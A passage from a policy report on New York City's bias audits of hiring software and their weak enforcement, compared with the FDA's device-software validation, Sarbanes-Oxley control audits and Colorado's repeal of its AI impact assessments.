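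s / (n + x) ≤ true rate ≤ (s + x) / (n + x).

The tool rejected every unknown applicant at the lower extreme and selected every one at the upper.

For example, take a group with 100 known applicants, of whom the tool selected 45, and suppose that the top group's rate is 0.5. The published ratio is 0.45/0.5 = 0.9. If 60 applicants are of unknown race, the group's true rate could be as low as 45/160, or 0.28, and as high as 105/160, or 0.66. Dividing by 0.5 gives a ratio anywhere from 0.56 to 1.31. (At the upper extreme, this group would itself have the highest rate, so the former top group's ratio would fall to 0.76.)

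The researchers calculated these ranges wherever an audit disclosed the number of missing applicants. For 70% of the ratios, the lower end was below 0.8. That lower end assumes that every missing applicant belonged to the group in question and that the other groups' rates stayed the same, which can't be true of all the groups at once. When the researchers instead divided the missing applicants among the groups in the same proportions as the known ones, the share of ratios with a lower end below 0.8 fell to 28%. If the group in the example made up a fifth of the known applicants, it would get 12 of the 60 missing ones, and its ratio would lie between 0.80 and 1.02.

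The 70% and 28% figures are shares of ratios that could be below 0.8 if the tool had rejected all the missing applicants assigned to a group, not shares of tools that are biased. The lower figure isn't necessarily more realistic, because people who don't state their race may differ from those who do.

Auditors could narrow the range with little extra work by publishing how many of the missing applicants the tool selected, which DCWP doesn't require. If it selected 30 of the 60, the ratio in the example would be between 0.69 and 1.15. The low end assumes that the group includes all 30 rejected applicants and none of the selected ones, and the high end assumes the reverse.

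### Invented scores and the market for audits

About three-quarters of the reports used records of real applicants and 16% used test data, which the rule allows when there are too few real records. The researchers couldn't identify the type of data in the rest. The rule defines test data only as data that isn't historical, and some auditors took advantage of this. In at least one audit, a random number generator produced the applicants' scores. In a large sample, random scores will give every group a ratio close to 1, however biased the software is. Another audit used test data in which every group had exactly the same selection rate.

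Audits that used real data could also be uninformative. Gerchick and colleagues found identical results in audits of HireVue's tools posted by different employers, and thought it likely that JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington had published figures from the same analyses. This may well be legal, since DCWP lets employers pool their data. But someone applying to JetBlue often couldn't tell how many, if any, of the people in the audit had applied there. In 62% of the audits, the researchers couldn't identify the job.

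Three firms produced more than half of the reports, with Holistic AI and DCI at 20% each and BABL AI at 16%. At least eight other auditors produced most of the rest. In such a small market, one firm's method can affect much of the public record, as DCI's comparison groups did. Having a few firms with settled methods could also make audits easier to compare, and some of DCI's audits were more informative than the rule required because they reported results at more than one cutoff. The greater worry is that the client still chooses and pays the auditor, as factories did in Gujarat before the experiment there. Almost all the organisations with reports from both 2023 and 2024 kept the same auditor.

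Some auditors and vendors also drew conclusions that their figures couldn't support. One vendor wrote that an audit had ensured its screening was "not influenced by any biases", but the published version didn't seem to include the number of applicants in each group. One auditor stated whether tools had "passed", even when it didn't know the race or sex of most applicants. The researchers found no published audit in which that firm had failed a tool on anything.

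Two of the six researchers work for the American Civil Liberties Union, whose New York affiliate had campaigned for a stricter law. The team published its data and code, so sceptical readers can check the counts.

### The Comptroller repeats the city's review

In December 2025 the State Comptroller published a review of how DCWP had enforced the law during its first two years. DCWP had examined 32 companies with published audits, which it found through the Cornell and ACLU research, and identified one problem. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that, for the review, the Comptroller's staff examined the same companies and identified at least 17 potential violations. These concerned the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and where companies had posted the results.

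Nobody has fully investigated the 17 potential violations, and a single company may account for several. Still, the gap is too large for a few borderline judgements to explain. DLA Piper reports that DCWP had written an "Enforcement Workbook" for such reviews and could consult the city's technology office, but used neither when it decided whether companies had broken the law. All 32 companies had published an audit, so even a perfect review would have missed any employer that should have published one and hadn't.

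DCWP relied mainly on complaints to find those employers. The Comptroller's staff tested this by calling 311, the city's information line, with complaints about hiring software. Three-quarters of the calls never reached DCWP, and one caller was advised to complain to the employer. Many applicants would never call, because those who get no notice may not know that software was involved.

DCWP replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that limited resources had led it to rely on complaints. It accepted ten of the Comptroller's thirteen recommendations and part of another. It promised to route and track complaints properly, train its staff, consult the technology office, check that employers renew their audits each year, and use interviews and demonstrations of the software in its investigations. It declined to:

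- research why it received so few complaints;
- set up a process for finding violations that nobody had complained about;
- fully investigate the potential violations the Comptroller had found, though it said it might review some of them.

These refusals undermine DCWP's defence, because all three steps would have helped show whether violations were rare. Vilda Vera Mayuga, then the commissioner, had told the City Council in June 2025 that DCWP had not received many complaints and would continue with "an education-first approach". A low number of complaints is weak evidence of compliance when most calls are misdirected.

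Mayuga's other explanations were better. She pointed out that the term "bias audit" was undefined when the Council passed the law, and that DCWP had consulted auditors, businesses and civil rights groups to define it. A shortage of staff and expertise is also a fair reason not to inspect thousands of employers, but a weaker excuse for missing so much in 32 published documents, especially with a workbook and a technology office available.

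Wright and colleagues had partly blamed the statute, which they read as giving DCWP no power to investigate on its own initiative. The Comptroller's staff concluded that DCWP could look for violations without a complaint but rarely did, according to Timko and Schmidt. If the Comptroller is right, DCWP chose to wait for complaints. (Timko and Schmidt write for DCI, which sells these audits and would benefit from stricter enforcement, but the law firms' accounts of the review are similar.)

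### Enforcement in 2026

Samuel Levine became DCWP commissioner at the start of 2026. In March, he told the City Council that the department had conducted more than 52,000 inspections and 1,230 investigations the previous year (Levine, 2026, *Testimony of Commissioner Samuel A.A. Levine*). He described cases against a storage company, a solar company, delivery apps and employment agencies. In his May testimony, he added cases involving fast-food franchises and a car dealer.

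The commissioner didn't mention Local Law 144 in either testimony. Neither was presented as a complete list, so DCWP may have acted without announcing it. But he was listing victories over companies and would have had little reason to leave out a fine under such a prominent AI law. In August the Washington Legal Foundation still described enforcement activity as "quiet".

Levine's views on regulation may be part of the reason. In an April speech about companies that use personal data to set prices and wages, published as *Remarks as Prepared* (2026), he rejected the idea that more disclosure could fix large imbalances of power. He preferred clear limits, such as a minimum wage for delivery workers, but accepted that transparency and algorithmic accountability measures could be "part of the toolkit". Local Law 144 is mostly a disclosure law, and it sets no limit on bias for him to enforce.

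The New York City Council hasn't changed the duty to audit under Local Law 144. Its *A Local Law to conduct a study and publish a report* (2026) orders a study of how hiring software and other algorithms affect the city's own employees, but doesn't amend that law.

Enforcement may still increase. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026) reported in October that the city's AI strategy emphasised enforcing existing laws. A month later, WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) advised companies to inventory their automated hiring tools and expect more aggressive investigations. Levine's May budget would add 181 positions by fiscal year 2029, which would make it harder for DCWP to blame a shortage of staff.

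### Where the failures came from

The table sorts the main failures by cause and shows whether each amounts to capture or drift.

| Failure | Main cause | Capture or drift? |
|---|---|---|
| A low ratio has no consequence | Statute | Neither |
| Employers owe the audit but vendors often hold the data | Statute | Neither |
| Employers can easily decide that their tools are exempt | Statute and rule | Incomplete case for capture |
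| Nobody keeps a public list of audits | Statute and rule | Neither |
| Invented scores and inconsistent comparison groups | Auditors' choices, with little guidance in the rule | Neither |
| Audits paid for but not published | Employers' choices | Neither |
| New yearly audits that reuse old data | Employers' and auditors' choices | Possible drift |
| Lost complaints and missed violations | Weak enforcement | Neither |

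The later studies show that the narrow definition of a covered tool mattered, since it is the main reason outsiders can't calculate a compliance rate. But the studies add no evidence about who asked for that definition, so the case for regulatory capture remains incomplete.

Auditors who invent scores and employers who hide results also benefit at the expense of the law's purpose, but they haven't changed what the law requires. An employer that uses a covered tool and withholds its audit is breaking the law. An audit of random numbers is bad work that the rule doesn't clearly forbid, but DCWP could forbid it. If audit firms persuaded DCWP to accept such audits, the evidence of regulatory capture would be much stronger.

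Drift is hard to establish from two years of reports. Gerchick and colleagues found 2024 successors for only 13 of 25 reports from 2023. Some employers may have stopped using their tools, and some renewals may not have been due when the search ended in early November. Some of the 13 successors seemed to cover the same period as the year before, and an audit that analyses the same applicants again can't detect a change in how the tool treats people.

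DCWP's enforcement was weak from the start, so it didn't drift, but it could cause drift. Edelman found that judges came to accept employers' usual practices as evidence of compliance. Something similar could happen here if DCWP keeps approving audits like those the Comptroller questioned, and "bias audit" would gradually come to mean whatever employers usually publish.

DCWP could fix several of these faults by amending its rule to ban invented scores, specify the comparison group, and require auditors to report how many applicants of unknown race or sex the tool selected. A central registry, which Gerchick and colleagues recommend, would make the audits much easier to find, but it would still omit employers that consider themselves exempt. The Council could fix this by requiring every employer that scores applicants with software to file either an audit or a signed statement explaining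 why the law doesn't apply. Inspectors could then check a sample of the statements, and researchers could estimate how many employers comply.

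## Revising or repealing a test requirement: medical software, company accounts and Colorado's AI law

New York City's hiring audits are three years old, and officials may still fix, keep or abolish them. Regulators and legislators have already made this choice for other tests. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) took more than twenty years to correct how medical device makers tested their factory software. Accounting regulators cut back an expensive audit after three years. Colorado repealed its requirement for yearly AI assessments before any company had to do one.

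### Why device makers took so many screenshots

Since 1978, the FDA has required manufacturers to validate the software they use to make medical devices. Under its 1996 regulation, which took effect in June 1997, a manufacturer "shall validate computer software for its intended use according to an established protocol". This rule covers programs such as a steriliser's controller or a spreadsheet of defects, while other provisions cover the software inside a pacemaker. The regulation didn't specify how much testing was enough or what a protocol had to contain.

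In its 2002 guidance, *General Principles of Software Validation*, the FDA told manufacturers to match their effort to the risk. An automated milling machine might need very little testing if the manufacturer fully checked its output before release, but the controller for a sterilisation cycle might need a lot. The FDA also told manufacturers to keep a list of user requirements, a protocol, acceptance criteria, test cases with results, and a summary. The test cases were supposed to cover all applicable user functions, as well as startup, shutdown, alarms and operators' mistakes. A cautious compliance manager could easily conclude that every program needed all of this.

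According to Novak (2026), a consultant, most companies never adopted the risk-based part and often took a screenshot of each step of every test case, however trivial. Davidson, in *Advancing the Transition to Computer Software Assurance*, traces the habit to the 1990s, when device makers wrote much of their own software and testing everything may have been appropriate. They later switched to commercial programs that the vendors had already tested, but kept retesting every feature because they feared an FDA inspector would object to anything less.

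Matlis's *Stop Validating Computer Systems to Death!* put the cost of validating a system at 1 to 1.5 times the cost of installing it. In 2018, a joint team from the FDA and industry estimated that each scripted test took 14 hours and that an unscripted one would take two. It calculated that a $10 billion company with 100 systems could save $1.62 million a year by switching. At $90 an hour, that is about 15 tests per system. The team was promoting the change, so its figures are probably optimistic.

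Heavy validation may also have made factories less safe. The FDA had found that software failures caused 242 of 3,140 device recalls between 1992 and 1998, and that 192 of those came from changes made after the product's first release, which is a good reason to test changes carefully. But if every update requires weeks of paperwork, companies have a reason to postpone updates, and Davidson reports that many fell behind and ran outdated or insufficiently validated systems.

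This is a fairly clear case of drift. The regulation's wording had little to do with the change, and the goal shifted from software that works to paperwork that would pass an inspection. Francisco Vicenty, the FDA manager responsible for the issue, said in 2020 that validation had become largely a way to produce evidence for auditors, according to the software vendor Enzyme (2020). Consultants who sold validation services presumably benefited, but fear of inspectors is enough to explain the practice. Vicenty also accepted much of the blame on the FDA's behalf. *An Interview with Francisco (Cisco) Vicenty* (Matlis, 2018) gives the main cause as the agency's failure to make clear what it expected.

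### One spreadsheet, validated twice

The FDA published a new approach in draft in September 2022 and in final form in September 2025, then reissued it the following February as *Computer Software Assurance for Production and Quality Management System Software* (2026). One of its examples is a spreadsheet that collects and graphs data on defective products. The table compares how a cautious company would have validated the spreadsheet before with how the FDA now suggests validating it. The times are calculated by applying the joint team's estimates to the five things the FDA's hypothetical tester checks.

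| | Old practice | Current guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Before testing | Write and approve user requirements, a protocol and acceptance criteria | Write down what the spreadsheet is for and what would happen if it failed |
| Testing | Follow a step-by-step script for each function, with screenshots | Try to create, read, update and delete an analysis, and watch whether the calculations update correctly |
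| Record | All of the above, every test result and a summary | A short note of the use, risk, tests, problems, conclusion, tester and date |
| Time for five tests | 70 hours | 10 hours |

In the FDA's example, the tester accidentally types text into a field meant for numbers, and the spreadsheet shows an error. The company adds a rule that only accepts numbers, tests again and records both the problem and the fix. Someone following a script would have found this only if the script's author had thought of it. (The 2002 guidance did recommend testing for operators' mistakes, so a good script might have included it.)

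The company can do so little testing because other inspections stop defective products from leaving the factory. If it relied on the spreadsheet to decide which products to release, with nobody checking, an error could send a faulty device to a patient. The FDA would call that a "high process risk", for which it suggests more rigorous testing, such as detailed scripts. The same program can therefore need ten hours of testing in one factory and several weeks in another.

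The weak point of the new approach is that the manufacturer makes this judgement itself. A company might rate the spreadsheet as low risk because it also carries out other inspections, then drop one of them two years later to save money. The spreadsheet would be unchanged, but the reason for testing it lightly would no longer apply, and somebody would have to remember that the rating depended on the dropped inspection.

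### Changing the practice without changing the rule

At an FDA webinar on the draft *Computer Software Assurance for Production and Quality System Software* (2022), a participant named Yogesh asked whether the FDA would amend the regulation, since it required "an established protocol" and unscripted testing might not have one. Vicenty replied that there was a lot of flexibility in what counted as a protocol, but that testers would still have to set objectives and document their work. The FDA thus interpreted the existing wording more loosely, which it could do fairly easily because it had written the regulation itself.

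The binding text changed soon afterwards for a different reason. On February 2, 2026, the FDA replaced most of its quality regulation with the international standard ISO 13485, which requires validation to be proportionate to risk. For 24 years that principle had appeared only in guidance, which companies were free to ignore.

Manufacturers had asked the FDA for clearer expectations and a more flexible approach, and the change saves them money. In principle, it also serves the purpose of the requirement, because testers can spend their time on the software that could hurt someone. Nobody has yet shown that the change makes devices safer. Its effect will depend largely on whether inspectors accept a one-page record. At the webinar, the FDA promised to train inspectors once the guidance was final.

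### What an "assessment" of company accounts meant

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002 after accounting scandals at Enron, WorldCom and other companies. Section 404(a) requires a public company's managers to assess each year whether its "internal control over financial reporting" is effective. Internal controls are routines that prevent or catch errors in the accounts, such as having a second employee approve large payments. Section 404(b) requires the company's outside auditor to "attest to, and report on" the managers' assessment.

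The Act didn't define what either of them had to do. Instead, it created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a private nonprofit that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) supervises, to write standards for auditors. Under the Board's Auditing Standard No. 2, adopted in 2004, the auditor had to:

- give its own opinion on whether the controls worked, as well as an opinion on the managers' assessment;
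- follow transactions of every major type through the company's systems each year;
- collect the principal evidence itself instead of relying on the company's staff;
- gather enough new evidence each year for the audit to stand on its own.

The PCAOB interpreted "attest" to mean that auditors must examine the same controls again. This was more demanding than reviewing how the managers reached their conclusion, which the word could also have meant. The PCAOB based the standard's requirements on an existing framework for internal control, known as COSO after the committee that wrote it, which gave auditors criteria for judging the controls.

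The SEC predicted in 2003 that the managers' part would cost an average of $91,000 per company per year. Financial Executives International, an association of finance managers, surveyed 217 companies after the first year and found an average total cost of $4.36 million, including about $1.3 million in auditors' fees. The SEC's figure left out those fees, but even without them the companies spent more than thirty times the forecast. However, they were much larger than average, with revenues of around $5 billion.

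Auditors and consultants gained the most. Small companies reported paying consultants between $3,000 and $1.4 million, according to a 2006 study by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal programmes for Congress. Fox News' *Sarbanes-Oxley Takes Toll on Smaller Firms* reported that companies worth $75 million or less paid a median of $1.14 in audit fees for every $100 of revenue, while those worth more than $1 billion paid 13 cents. These fees cover the whole audit, so section 404 accounts for only part of the difference.

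The fees alone don't show regulatory capture. Auditors had just failed to stop several enormous frauds, so the Board had an obvious reason to demand more work from them, and nobody has traced a particular requirement to an auditing firm's request. Auditors also had reason to do more than the standard required, because the Board inspected their work and investors could sue them.

### Auditing Standard No. 5

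After monitoring the audits for two years, the Board concluded that they had improved financial reporting, but that costs had been "greater than expected" and some of the work seemed unnecessary (PCAOB). It proposed a replacement in December 2006. The replacement, PCAOB's *Auditing Standard No. 5* (2007), applied to financial years ending on or after November 15, 2007.

MACPA's *PCAOB follows through with new auditing standard* lists the standard's stated aims, which included concentrating on the most important matters and adapting the audit to a company's size. An auditor now starts with the accounts most likely to contain a serious error and works down to the controls that protect them. Suppose a retailer records $2 billion in sales and keeps $500 of petty cash in each of its 200 shops. The petty cash totals $100,000, too little to mislead an investor, so the auditor can concentrate on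 sales. An auditor working through a list of controls might have tested both.

The Board also let auditors rely more on other people's work and on what they had learned in earlier years. It had defined a "material weakness", the most serious kind of fault, as one with "more than a remote likelihood" of letting a material error through. It changed that phrase to a "reasonable possibility". The two phrases meant the same thing in accounting, but some auditors had been treating very unlikely errors as more than remote.

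The Board's most surprising change was to drop the auditor's separate opinion on the managers' assessment, even though that opinion was the closest match to what Congress had written. The Board kept the direct opinion on the controls, which it had added itself, presumably because investors care more about whether the controls work than about how well the managers checked them.

Smaller public companies had lobbied for a new standard, according to Accounting Today's *PCAOB Approves New Audit Standard No. 5*. Daniel Goelzer, a member of the Board, warned in PCAOB's *Statement on Adoption of Auditing Standard No. 5 and Related Proposals* that "how a standard is implemented matters as much as how it is written," and the Board promised to use its inspections to make sure auditors did what it intended. By then, device makers had been ignoring the FDA's risk-based advice for five years. The new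 audit standard saved companies money, though less than many had hoped. An SEC staff survey published in 2009 found that the average yearly cost of section 404 for companies that needed the auditor's opinion fell from $2.87 million to $2.33 million, or 19%.

### Whether the audits were worth the money

Small companies wanted an exemption more than a better standard. The SEC repeatedly postponed the auditor's part of the requirement for those with less than $75 million in publicly held shares, and in 2010 Congress exempted them permanently. In 2012 Congress exempted most newly listed companies for up to five years, and in 2020 the SEC exempted some companies with low revenue. These exemptions allow comparisons between companies with the audit and companies without it.

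GAO's *Sarbanes-Oxley Act* (2025) found that audit fees at a sample of 96 companies rose by a median of $219,000, or 13%, in the year a company lost its exemption, then mostly levelled off. GAO reported in 2013 that exempt companies corrected their published accounts more often than others, which suggests that the audits prevent some errors. But exempt companies also tend to be smaller, and small companies may make more mistakes anyway.

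The newer report adds less evidence than it seems to. In a sample of 100 corrections, 41 of the 56 exempt companies (73%) admitted to ineffective controls and material weaknesses, compared with 26 of the other 44 (59%). That difference could be due to chance (z ≈ 1.5). The sample also includes only companies that had to correct their accounts, so it can't show how many errors the audits prevented.

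In 2017, the accounting researchers Weili Ge, Allison Koester and Sarah McVay estimated that exempt companies saved $388 million in audit fees between 2007 and 2014, but lost $719 million in earnings because they left weak controls unrepaired. The second figure is much less certain than the first because it depends on an estimate of how many companies had weaknesses they hadn't disclosed.

Critics told a House subcommittee in June 2025 that the costs go beyond fees. Allen (2025) presented research suggesting that the audits may reduce innovation at young companies. Arcutis, a developer of skin disease treatments, had spent $11 million on the audits since its founding in 2016, according to Thomson Reuters' *House Panel Revisits Sarbanes-Oxley as Smaller Companies Cite Rising Burdens*. Another witness, Cunningham of the University of Delaware, raised the more basic objection that "compliance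 is not the same as accuracy". A company with excellent controls can still publish false accounts.

In May 2026 the SEC proposed a much larger exemption. It would excuse 80.8% of companies that file on domestic forms from the auditor's check, according to Hunton's *SEC Proposes Changes to Public Company Filer Status Framework*, but those companies account for only 6.5% of the value of publicly held shares. The managers of every public company would still have to do their own assessment, as Weaver's *SEC Proposes Sweeping Changes to Filer Status and Registered Offerings* points out. The exemption is sensible if the purpose is to protect as much of investors' money as possible for a given cost, though people with savings in the exempt companies might object to losing the auditor's check.

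### Colorado's duty of "reasonable care"

Colorado's SB 24-205, which Governor Jared Polis signed in May 2024, was the first broad state law on AI. It covered "high-risk" systems, meaning those that made or were a substantial factor in decisions about jobs, loans, housing, health care and similar matters. Developers and the companies using their systems had to take "reasonable care" to protect people from algorithmic discrimination. Most companies using such a system also had to complete an impact assessment every year and after any substantial modification. The assessment had to describe the system's purpose and data, the risk of discrimination and the steps taken to reduce it, and the metrics used to judge performance.

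The Act didn't specify which metrics to use or what result would require action. Suppose a lender's software approves 60% of 1,000 white applicants and 50% of 1,000 Black applicants. The gap satisfies the four-fifths rule but is statistically significant, so one assessor could approve the software and another could recommend changing it. The lender could argue that either assessment showed reasonable care, but it wouldn't know whether the attorney general agreed until he investigated.

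Businesses objected from the start to this uncertainty and to the amount of work. Polis signed the Act with reservations, saying it created a "complex compliance regime," and set up a working group to revise it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026). Legislators failed to agree on amendments in their regular 2025 session. Polis called a special session that August, partly to try again, but they agreed only to delay the Act's effective date from February 1 to June 30, 2026.

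In April 2026 xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, sued to block the Act, arguing that parts of it violated the constitutional rights to free speech and equal protection. The US Justice Department then moved to join the case, according to *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026) by the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an advocacy group that had supported strong state AI laws. The state's attorney general agreed with xAI to postpone enforcement, and the judge ordered him not to investigate violations until two weeks after a ruling on xAI's request for an injunction.

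No such ruling came before the legislature passed SB 26-189 by a large majority. Polis signed the bill on May 14, about six weeks before the original duties were due to start. The judge's order also covered any replacement law and gave xAI until June 11 to file a new request.

### What the new law keeps

SB 26-189 takes effect on January 1, 2027 unless a court blocks it.

| | SB 24-205 | SB 26-189 |
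|---|---|---|
| Duty to prevent discrimination | Reasonable care | None beyond existing discrimination law |
| Testing and assessment | Yearly impact assessment and a risk management programme | None |
| Information from developers | Detailed documentation, including how they had evaluated the system | Uses, training data, known limitations and risks, and instructions |
| Notice to people affected | Before the decision and after a bad outcome | Same, with an explanation within 30 days of a bad outcome |
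| Correction and human review | Yes | Yes, with review where "commercially reasonable" |
| Enforcement | Attorney general only | Attorney general only, usually after 60 days to fix the problem |

Some of the surviving duties are more precise than before. The person who reviews a decision must have the training and authority to change it, must look at the relevant evidence, and can't simply defer to the software. The new law covers any system whose output affects the decision and is more than a trivial factor in it, which is considerably broader than New York City's definition of a hiring tool. The attorney general must also write rules on what the notices must contain.

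But notices can't replace an assessment. Suppose an employer's software rejects 500 of 1,000 men and 600 of 1,000 women. All 1,100 rejected applicants receive an accurate explanation, and some ask for a human review. None of the explanations shows that the software rejects women more often. That pattern appears only when somebody adds up the results, which the employer no longer has to do.

The new law requires developers to disclose *known* risks but not to look for them, so a developer must tell its customers about any bias its tests find but can avoid having anything to disclose by not testing. Insurers face even lighter requirements, because the new law generally treats them as compliant if they fall under the state's separate insurance law, for which Colorado has yet to adopt a test.

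### Two views of the repeal

EPIC complained that legislators had removed "many important safety and testing requirements", including the duty of care, the assessments and reports to the attorney general. It also pointed out that many industries likely to use such software are exempt from what remains, and that people can't sue under the law themselves. (They can still sue under the state's discrimination laws, and SB 26-189 divides liability between the developer and the user according to fault.)

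Critics of the original Act thought it demanded a lot of paperwork from companies that had done nothing wrong. Senator Robert Rodriguez, who sponsored both laws, came to agree in part. He called the first law "pretty aggressive" in CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* (2026) and added that he may have been ahead of his time.

The complaint about vague terms was a good reason to define them. Legislators could have named a metric and a threshold, or waited for the attorney general, who had the power to make rules on what an assessment must contain. They removed the assessments instead, which addressed the other complaint, that assessments were too much work.

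The change can reasonably be seen as regulatory capture. Industry pressed for it, companies benefited, and the law lost its main tool for finding discrimination. Davis Wright Tremaine, a law firm that advises businesses and plainly prefers the new law, names "extensive pushback by industry" as one reason for it. The best alternative explanation is xAI's lawsuit, since legislators may have wanted to save what they could of the law from a hostile court and federal government. But Polis had wanted a lighter law for two years before xAI sued, and a threat to the Act's discrimination provisions doesn't explain why legislators dropped every duty to assess a system's performance.

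### Revising with and without experience

| | Device software | Company accounts | Colorado's AI law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time until revision | 28 years after the regulation took effect | 3 years after the first standard | 2 years, before the duties began |
| Trigger | Cost, delayed upgrades and confusion about what inspectors wanted | Costs far above the forecast | Objections to burden and vagueness, then a lawsuit |
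| Who asked | Manufacturers and some FDA staff | Mainly smaller public companies | Businesses, the governor and xAI |
| Did the purpose survive? | Probably, if companies rate risks honestly | Yes for large companies, partly for small ones | Only in part: people learn about decisions, but nobody has to test for bias |

Regulated companies asked for less work in all three cases, so such a request is a poor guide to whether a revision will weaken a law. Because the FDA and the PCAOB could see what companies and auditors were doing, they could identify work that achieved little, such as taking screenshots of a spreadsheet, and remove it while keeping the duty to test. Colorado repealed its law and the EU delayed its high-risk rules before anyone had that kind of evidence.

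The speed of revision also mattered. The PCAOB watched the first audits closely and replaced its standard within three years. The FDA let an expensive misunderstanding continue for two decades after publishing guidance that should have prevented it. With a scheduled review, the FDA might have caught the problem sooner. On the day he signed SB 26-189, Polis signed a law that requires Colorado's agencies to review their rules every five years, according to CBS News.

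Colorado could have tried assessments on a small scale first, perhaps with state agencies or a few large employers. Companies could fairly have complained about paying for assessments under a law widely expected to change, but a year of results from even twenty employers would have shown legislators what an assessment cost and whether it found any discrimination.
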